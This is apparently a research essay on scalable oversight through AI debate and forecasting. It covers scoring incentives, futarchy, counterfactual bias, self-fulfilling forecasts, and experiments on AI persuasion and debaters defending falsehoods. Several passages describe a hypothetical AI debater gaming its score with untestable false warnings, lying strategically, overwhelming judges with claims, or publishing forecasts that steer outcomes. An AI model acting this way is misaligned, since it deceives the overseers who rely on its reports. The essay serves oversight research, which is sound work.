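An overseer choosing between policies has to rely on claims like "if we adopt this policy, that will follow". Each claim is a conditional forecast, which becomes a counterfactual if the overseer chooses another policy. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a compelling lie might win a debate over which of two immigration policies to choose. A country that adopts one of the policies will find out only whether the debaters lied about that one.

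### Warnings that nobody tests

Suppose Alice proposes 100 plans and Bob looks for dangers in them. He gives 30 of them a 40% chance each of ending in disaster, and the other 70 a 1% chance each. The overseer rejects the 30 and approves the 70, which all go well. Bob's average Brier score on the approved plans is 0.0001, which is almost perfect. If the 30 rejected plans would have gone well too, his warnings would have scored 0.16 each and raised his average over all 100 plans to 0.048. But nobody carried those plans out, so his record shows no mistakes.

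False reassurance is riskier for Bob than a false warning, because the overseer approves the plan and sees what happens. If developers train him on outcomes and the overseer listens to him, he can protect his score by warning against any plan he is unsure about. Even an honest warning doesn't raise his score, because the overseer rejects the plan and never finds out whether he was right.

Experts can profit from lying in this way even if they don't care which option is chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The company pays experts for improving on the current forecast, but only for the option it chooses.

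| Chance of profit | Current forecast | Expert's belief | Expert's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Wind | 40% | 40% | 0% |

If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they agreed with the wind forecast. If the expert says wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to improve the Brier score of the solar forecast by (0.67 − 0.33)², or about 0.11. The company then chooses the option the expert thinks is worse, and the expert loses nothing by lying about wind.

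### Conditional and causal forecasts

Honest forecasts can mislead an overseer too. Suppose governments adopt a jobs policy in every economic crisis and at no other time.

| | With the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in a crisis | 8% | 10% |
| Unemployment in normal times | – | 5% |

Suppose a policy lowers unemployment by two percentage points in a crisis, and governments adopt it only in a crisis. Someone who hears only that a government will adopt it should forecast 8% unemployment, because the news means there is a crisis. Someone who hears only that a government won't adopt it should forecast 5%. Both forecasts are accurate, but a debater could quote them to argue that the policy raises unemployment by three points.

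In Judea Pearl's notation, the conditional forecast is P(X | policy), the chance of X given that someone adopts the policy. The causal forecast is P(X | do(policy)), the chance of X if the overseer intervenes to adopt it. To expose the flaw in Bob's argument, Alice has to ask what unemployment would be in a crisis without the policy. The 10% figure for that case is a counterfactual, because governments always adopt the policy in a crisis, so Bob can dispute it.

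FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) reports conditional forecasts from Claude Opus 5 of the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single event. The forecast was 62% if the US passed a legislative pause on training frontier AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model gave the pause itself only a 1.5% chance, and reasoned that such a sudden change of policy would almost certainly follow some great shock. The shock accounted for most of the 62%, so an overseer who read only the two headline numbers would wrongly conclude that a pause was extremely dangerous. The forecasts still pass the consistency check from the law of total probability, as they imply an overall risk of 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8%, or about 9%.

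FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecaster, now tells its model to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It recommends this when one person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. These conditions fit a charity choosing whether to fund a grant but not a vote in Congress. The company bases its confidence on reading the model's reasoning and reports no test of whether the resulting forecasts are correct about cause and effect.

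### Betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that decision-makers could use conditional prediction markets for advice. Traders in one market bet on the outcome if the policy goes ahead, and traders in another bet on the outcome if it doesn't. Once the decision is made, the organisers cancel and refund the bets in the market whose condition wasn't met. Under futarchy, Hanson's proposed form of government, voters choose the goals and a country adopts the policies that traders in these markets expect to meet them best.

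Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) shows how ordinary prediction markets can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a decision. In one day, the market's probability that a Democratic candidate in Maine would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the party's chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise by the 87-point rise suggests that the candidate dropping out would improve the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the day's news had no other effect on the party's chances. Conditional markets would have given an estimate before the news broke, but hardly anyone uses them to make decisions.

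Critics object that the refunds make these markets measure correlation. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) made this argument early on, and *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, revived it in June 2025. Suppose replacing a company's chief executive would slightly raise its share price, but there are rumours that the chair of the board hates the chief executive and would damage the company out of spite. A dismissal would suggest that the rumours are true, so traders should expect a lower share price if it happens, even though the dismissal itself would help.

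Dynomight also gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes, they should pay far more than 59 cents for a contract that returns a dollar if B lands heads. A trader who pays 90 cents gains 10 cents if B always lands heads. Otherwise B's price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the trader gets a refund. A user of the forecasting site Manifold ran this market, and traders bid B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), an article in the site's newsletter.

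In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson replied that such prices are biased, but attributed the bias to new information coming out after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. The Manifold market's prices were right by the time it closed. Following them then gives heads 59% + 41% × 60% = 84% of the time, more often than always flipping A does.

The problem is worse if the decision may come before the news. Dynomight suggested a version in which, each day, the organiser is as likely to close the market as to reveal the truth about B. The fair price of B before either happens is then

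0.59 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 74 cents,

where the bottom line is the chance that the bet on B will count. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B, although everyone knows that A is slightly better. Hanson's solution is to add a third option, waiting, and to hold a fresh market just before each possible decision. He also wants people who know what the decision-maker knows to be able to trade.

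Both sides are right about the coins and disagree mainly about how often real decisions follow the bad order. Debate follows it by default if the debaters state their forecasts at the start, because the overseer reads the arguments and decides afterwards. Collecting final forecasts after the last argument, from debaters who have seen everything the overseer has, would remove much of the bias, but not the effect of reasons the overseer keeps private.

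Prices for options that nobody expects to choose are hard to trust even with good timing. A commenter on Dynomight's post imagined a market on cancer treatments where one option is amputating the left leg, and there is a 1% chance that tests will show it to be the best. A trader can bid up its price at little risk, because the bet will probably count only if the tests support amputation. The price then reflects how well amputation works for patients who turn out to need it, and is a poor guide to how well it would work for this patient. The commenter argued that the market may still identify the best treatment, since traders lose this protection once an option looks likely to be chosen. But an overseer who wants to know how dangerous a rejected plan was cannot rely on such a price.

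### Choosing at random some of the time

Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) that scoring can make honesty every expert's best policy only if each option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company will never choose wind. Two experts who disagree only about wind then expect the same score as each other for any given report, so no scoring formula can give each of them a reason to report their own belief instead of the other's. Dynomight's post contains a similar proof for markets that refund bets on low-priced options.

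Their remedy is to choose at random some of the time and divide each score by the chance that the chosen option had of being picked. Suppose the company has a 95% chance of picking the option that looks best and a 5% chance of picking the other. If it picks the less likely option, it divides the expert's score by 0.05, which multiplies the score by 20.

An honest expert expects to gain 0.05 × 20 × 0.11 = 0.11 from correcting the solar forecast, even though the company will probably choose wind. An expert who lies about wind still expects 0.11 for solar, but there is now a 5% chance that the company picks wind. If it does, then by the expert's own belief, having called a 40% chance 0% worsens the score by 0.4² = 0.16 on average, before the multiplier. Multiplying by 20 offsets the 5% chance, so the expected loss is also 0.16. The lie therefore changes the expert's expected total to 0.11 −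 0.16 = −0.05, which is lower than the total for honesty.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are unlikely to be marked, unless those questions count for proportionally more.

The multiplier rises as an option's chance falls. At 0.1% the multiplier is 1,000, and the amount the decision-maker might have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. A decision-maker whose budget is 20 times the largest ordinary payment has to give every option at least a 5% chance, so it can't consider more than 20 options.

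The harm done by the random decisions themselves is a bigger problem for oversight. Suppose the overseer approves a random 5% of the plans that Bob said had a 40% chance of disaster. If his warnings were accurate, the chance of six approved plans in a row going well would be less than 5%, so six good results would discredit them. Getting six approvals would take about 120 such plans. But if Bob was honest and right, two or three of the six approved plans would end in disaster. As with ignoring a random half of an overseer's interventions, developers can accept this only where a failure would do little harm.

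Debaters also have to believe that the overseer will act on a random choice. Chen and colleagues do not find it credible that a manager would risk hiring the slower of two developers to keep the forecasts honest. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know each option's exact chance of being chosen, as long as they trust that none is zero. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) avoids deliberate randomness by having people report simultaneously. Because they can't see each other's reports, none knows which option will win, so each has a reason to be accurate about every option. This fails for a plan that every debater expects the overseer to reject.

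It is safer to randomise in the other direction, by rejecting some changes that a futarchy would have accepted rather than adopting some that it would have refused. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise be accepted. A commenter asked whether the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random, which seems right. If the markets favour 40 of 100 proposals, the system will reject about 62, only two of them at random, and counting bets on the other 60 would bring back the selection bias. With that correction, the method can show what approved plans achieve compared with doing nothing. It can't expose Bob's false warnings, because the plans he warned against still never go ahead.

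A company that needs advice but not probabilities can ask one expert to recommend an option and pay according to how well things turn out. Chen and colleagues show that this works for a company that wants the highest expected value, and that the company doesn't have to choose at random. Like the weighted scores, this method assumes that the expert has no other interest in the decision. If Alice's plan would give her a great deal of power, she might accept a bad score to get it approved.

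### Bounds instead of false certainty

When nobody can run a trial, debaters have to compare places that adopted a policy with places that didn't. The economist Charles Manski criticises analysts for drawing exact conclusions from such evidence, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the official 2010 forecast that the new US health-care law would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The forecast depended on how millions of people and firms would react, but it was a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

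Manski instead proposes starting with what the data show without any assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time. Suppose 40 of 100 regions adopted a jobs policy, and unemployment fell in 28 of them. It also fell in 30 of the 60 regions that did not adopt it. If all 100 had adopted the policy, unemployment would have fallen in at least 28 regions and at most 28 + 60 = 88. If none had, it would have fallen in at least 30 and at most 30 + 40 = 70.

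| Assumption | Falls if all adopt | Falls if none adopt | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 to 88 | 30 to 70 | −42 to +58 |
| The policy never does harm | 58 to 88 | 30 to 58 | 0 to +58 |
| Adopting regions had no better prospects than the others | 70 to 88 | 30 to 50 | +20 to +58 |
| Regions adopted at random | 70 | 50 | +20 |

Without assumptions, we can't even tell from the data whether the policy helps. The third assumption is that adopters would have done no better than the other regions if all of them had adopted the policy, or if none had. This is plausible if regions adopt the policy when they are in trouble. A debater who accepts this assumption can't go on claiming that the policy does nothing.

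Bob can use these bounds to challenge an exact forecast. If Alice says that the policy helps exactly 20 regions, he can ask why she believes that regions adopted it at random. If she can't defend that, the judge can use a weaker assumption, which gives a wider range. Manski argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less believable. The bounds ignore chance variation and describe only these 100 regions. Applying them to next year's policy also requires assuming that the future will be similar.

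Debaters and judges may also be too quick to accept that a policy has the effect people expect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 published studies of policy effects. The models were right 79.6% of the time overall but did badly when the result was counter-intuitive.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Some forecasts affect their own outcome because people believe them. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a shared forecasting system whether their rivals will stay cautious about releasing new models. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides that being the only cautious one is too risky, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true.

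Ordinary scoring can reward forecasts that help bring about the outcome they predict. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 95% makes a race 95% likely, while publishing 20% makes it 20% likely. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the second 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, where lower is better. A model optimized for this score would therefore publish 95%, making the race much more likely, because the outcome is then less uncertain.

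Arun mentions two possible fixes from earlier work on predictive models. One is to ask what would happen in a world without such forecasters. The other is to build a model that ignores how its forecasts affect people's behaviour. He notes that both have problems, and that the risk grows if the model can also act in the world between forecasts.

Developers could score answers to the first kind of question by sealing a random share of the forecasts until the outcome is known and scoring only those. A sealed forecast can't influence the companies, so the model can't improve its score by trying to steer them. If it expects a 40% chance of a race when nobody sees its answer, its best answer is 40%. But the companies read only the unsealed forecasts, and 40% may no longer be accurate once they have read one. In a debate, Bob could ask Alice for two probabilities, one if the companies see her forecast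 and one if they don't. If the two were far apart, the overseer would have reason to treat publishing the forecast as a policy with its own effects.

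## Experiments on whether argument improves forecasts

Bob's challenge to Alice's forecast helps an overseer only if it brings the judge's probability closer to the right one. Researchers have tested parts of this. In some experiments, language models discuss real forecasts, but every model is trying to get the answer right. In others, one debater defends a falsehood before a judge, but the questions are ones whose answers the researchers already know.

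### Models that discuss a forecast

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three models 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Each model made a forecast alone, read the whole group's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others were three copies of one model. The models in a group either all received the same background information or each received a different part of it.

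The table gives the results in log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.36. The p-value is the chance of a change at least this large if discussion made no difference.

| Models | Background information | Before discussion | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
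| Three different | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The improvement of 0.020 in the first row is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm made four comparisons and did not correct for this, so the improvement is also less certain than it looks. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Forecasts by copies of one model did not improve.

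Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help most when each model had different information. But the extra information, which a model had summarised from Metaculus comments, did not significantly improve even the forecasts models made alone. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what happens when debaters have useful facts to exchange.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, ran a better test of that on 375 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents collected before the market resolved. When copies of GPT-5.4 mini read the same documents and debated, their Brier score was 0.202, compared with 0.201 for a single copy that answered directly. The debating copies picked the right side more often (73.9% of the time against 66.7%) without improving their Brier score, which suggests that they were more overconfident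 when they were wrong.

The researchers then gave all three copies the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them. After one exchange of forecasts and reasons, the score improved to 0.178, compared with 0.206 without the exchange and 0.211 when the copies saw each other's numbers but not the reasons. A second exchange worsened the score to 0.196. The best version gave extra weight to forecasts far from 50% when combining them, and with equal weights its score was 0.196. Li and colleagues compared all these versions on the same questions, so the best score may be partly due to luck.

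Copies that read the same documents tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a shared mistake. If each of three forecasters has errors with variance v, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation c, the variance of their average forecast's error is

v(1 + 2c)/3.

When c is 1, the average is no better than one forecaster. In Li and colleagues' simple model, sharing half the evidence gives a correlation of 0.5, and the variance then falls by a third. This is a concern for debate because developers typically put copies of one model on both sides. A reward for winning might make the copies look for different evidence, but these experiments didn't offer one.

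In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches were played. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite predicted 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches. They exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a forecast. The agreed forecasts were more accurate on average than the mean of the three initial forecasts. When the researchers combined forecasts from several groups of models, discussion improved accuracy on 31 of the 44 events.

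The models had no search tool, and their training data ended before the draw for the tournament. Even so, the difference in accuracy between the groups and Polymarket's prices was small enough to be due to chance, though 44 events from one tournament are too few to show that the groups were as good as the market. Gemini forecasting alone was more accurate than the groups, but an overseer could not have taken advantage of this, because nobody knew before the tournament which model would do best. The forecasting experiment had no groups made up of copies of one model, so we can't tell whether the gain depended on using different models.

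Having one model write both sides of the argument takes fewer resources. Schoenegger and colleagues included a simulated debate among the prompts they tested on 100 questions. The debate prompt changed the average Brier score by −0.003, which could easily be due to chance.

More argument does not always improve results. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), models debated trades in simulated markets. A debate among three models gave the best returns for the risk taken, but one among four models over five rounds lost 0.27%. The paper attributes the loss to the models agreeing too readily. Their measured reasoning quality stayed at about 0.83 to 0.85 throughout the losing debate, so a judge who relied on how well they argued would have had little warning of the loss.

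*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model research a question separately. A further step, closer to a judge, looks up base rates and checks the copies' factual claims before the system gives one probability. When Li and colleagues ran a version of this system on their fixed documents, it scored 0.247, worse than a single direct forecast. Being unable to search may have hurt its score.

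In all these experiments, the models were supposed to produce a good forecast together. None had to defend a falsehood, and none gained by misleading anyone. The Metaculus and World Cup questions also resolved within months. The results show that exchanging reasons can slightly improve short-range forecasts, especially when the participants know different things, but not whether a judge can tell an honest forecaster from a dishonest one.

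### Debates in which one side defends a falsehood

Carro and colleagues did assign falsehoods. In their debates on little-known science and technology, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges' accuracy rose by 16 points, as the first section described. It started low partly because the researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The final accuracy of 57.6% is much less impressive than the rise, since guessing between the two statements would be right 50% of the time.

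Judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Among judgments made after reading a debate, those with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the total. Groups that voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by confidence, were correct 65.3% of the time. An overseer could therefore do better by using several judges and giving less weight to the less confident ones.

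AI judges that began with a false belief were much harder to correct. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true belief about each topic and others to hold a false one. After the debates, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% in the first group and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% in the second. Debate did more to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. This is worrying for forecasts about 2100, because people start with widely different views and the evidence against any of them is weaker than it would be on a settled question.

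Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose whether to agree with a proposed answer, so no debater had to argue for a claim it judged false. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers. That rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when judges heard only the model that proposed the answer. Nearly all of the reduction came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

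This result depends on a critic being able to name an input on which a computer program fails, so that the judge can work through that input. Bob can do something similar if Alice misquotes a poll or gets the date of a trial wrong, but not if she claims that a three-point lead in August makes victory 95% likely.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped judges only when the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked what the critic said. Developers could test the first condition for forecasting by comparing the critic's and the judge's scores on resolved questions. The second can be met only for the parts of a forecast that someone can check now. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges became much less likely to verify anything once a critic joined in, and treated the critic's view as testimony. A judge of a distant forecast may have little choice but to do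 the same. Elasky and colleagues call it an untested hypothesis that their result extends to subjects without automatic checks.

Earlier experiments give another reason for caution. Debate has worked best when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, because they could quote the part that settled the question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with a single adviser and with a judge answering alone. According to Elasky and colleagues, the benefits of debate were weak or absent where the judge could see the same material as the debaters. A debate about an open forecast is more like this second situation because no passage contains the answer, though debaters may know more than the judge about polls or drug trials.

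### Persuasion without accuracy

A judge who can't check an argument may side with whoever is more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a conversation changed people's agreement with policies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Champion-level debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

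The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (correlation 0.05).

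So these systems persuaded people partly by giving them a great deal of information, which worked about equally well whether or not it was true. Most of the effect on opinions faded over the following months, but that wouldn't protect a judge who gives a verdict straight away.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations with a single persuader, so there was no opponent to point out the false claims. In a debate with equal word limits, neither side could win by writing five times as much. But Alice could still make many short claims that each take Bob longer to answer than they took her to make. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so the study can't show how often persuasion led people into error.

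Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured people's errors on a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers. At least three questions were forecasts, and the others were trivia and "illusion" questions. On each question, a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade the quiz taker of either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers and human persuaders could earn money for success.

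| Adviser | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the right answer | For the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Someone whose AI adviser is equally likely to argue for either answer would be right about 68.8% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone. These figures combine all three types of question, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

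Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. When people remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite its arguments, they followed its advice less often afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that people had learned to distrust it. A judge of long-range forecasts would have fewer chances to learn that an adviser is unreliable, because it is hard to recognize bad advice when nobody is confident of the answer.

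### The missing experiment

A search found no study in which two AI debaters argue opposing sides of an open forecast before a judge and researchers later score the judge's probability. The quiz comes closest, but it had only one adviser at a time. Existing methods would be enough to run this experiment.

Researchers could start with a few hundred questions that resolved after the training data of every debater and judge ended. Like Li and colleagues, they would give everyone a fixed set of documents, here all from before the forecast date. This avoids most of the leaks that affect tests on past events. Human judges may remember how past events turned out, so they need questions that haven't resolved yet.

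Assigning a debater to mislead the judge is harder with forecasts than with settled facts. Researchers can't simply tell one debater to argue for the outcome that didn't happen, because the evidence may have favoured that outcome. A better method is to ask the debater model for its private forecast first. One copy of the model then defends that forecast, and another tries to move the judge to a probability well above or below it, with the direction chosen at random.

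Suppose the private forecast is 70% and the misleading debater has to argue for 40%. The table shows invented results for a set of such questions, assuming the events happen 70% of the time. The last column is the expected Brier penalty beyond what a 70% forecast would receive.

| What the judge hears | Judge's final probability | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the documents | 55% | 0.0225 |
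| An honest adviser | 68% | 0.0004 |
| A misleading adviser | 45% | 0.0625 |
| A debate between the two | 62% | 0.0064 |

With an adviser who is honest half the time, the average penalty is 0.031, about five times the penalty after a debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, warn against relying on this comparison. The comparison mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. The researchers should therefore report results for the honest and misleading advisers separately, and add an adviser who can choose which number to defend.

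Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much higher a debater or adviser scores by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If the judge ends up 80% confident in the right answer when an adviser argues for it, and 60% confident in the wrong answer when an adviser argues for that, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or 0.29. In their small trial on 100 school mathematics problems, debate rewarded truth more than the other methods they tested. Letting the judge converse with a single adviser did worse on this measure than leaving the judge alone.

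For forecasts, the reward could depend on how close the judge ends up to the number a debater defends. In the invented debate, the judge finishes 8 points from the honest number and 22 from the misleading one, so the honest debater has an advantage of 14 points. With a lone adviser, the judge finishes 2 points from the adviser's number if the adviser is honest and 5 points from it if the adviser is misleading, so the advantage is only 3 points. Training with the debate would therefore give a model a much stronger incentive to be honest than training with a lone adviser.

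That measure compares the judge with the model's private forecast, which may be wrong. If the model privately assigns 70% to events that happen 40% of the time, a judge who sides with the honest debater becomes less accurate. The experiment therefore also needs the judge's Brier score against real outcomes. Scoring the private forecasts the same way would show how much of the model's knowledge the judge gained.

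In another comparison, the judge would see both debaters' numbers without their arguments. If the judge did just as well by settling somewhere between the two, the arguments would not have improved the forecast. Every condition should also use similar instructions. In *FutureSim*, Goel and colleagues ran three copies of DeepSeek v3.2 together and saw somewhat higher accuracy than when the copies ran separately. The difference was already there before the copies had seen anything from each other, possibly because the copies run together had been told they were competing.

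The experiment should separate lies about facts from misleading uses of true ones. In one version, the debaters could say anything, and an honest debater could win by showing that a quoted poll doesn't exist. In the other, they could cite only the supplied documents, and a program would reject any false quotation, so the judge would have to decide which debater had weighed the evidence properly. A debate about 2060 would depend most on this second task, on which existing debate experiments provide the least evidence. Both versions need equal word limits, and the researchers should count each side's claims to check whether the judge favours whoever makes more.

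Finally, researchers should split the results by how far ahead the forecasts look. They could ask about the same event several times, for example a month, six months and a year before it resolves, using only the documents available on each date. Comparing separate sets of short-range and long-range questions could mislead, because the two sets may cover different subjects. Foresight Arena estimates that detecting a difference of 0.02 in Brier score takes about 350 forecasts (see the section on track records). Three horizons would therefore need about 350 events and 1,050 debates for each version.

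The longest horizon such a test can cover is the time since the models' training data ended. In December 2026, models with data up to December 2024 could debate forecasts for at most two years ahead. Older models would allow longer horizons, but they argue and forecast less well. If debate improved the judge's score by 0.03 a month ahead and by 0.005 a year ahead, an overseer would have little reason to rely on it for forecasts about 2060. Relying on it would be more reasonable if the benefit stayed the same from one month to two years, but the overseer would still be assuming that the benefit lasted for another three decades.
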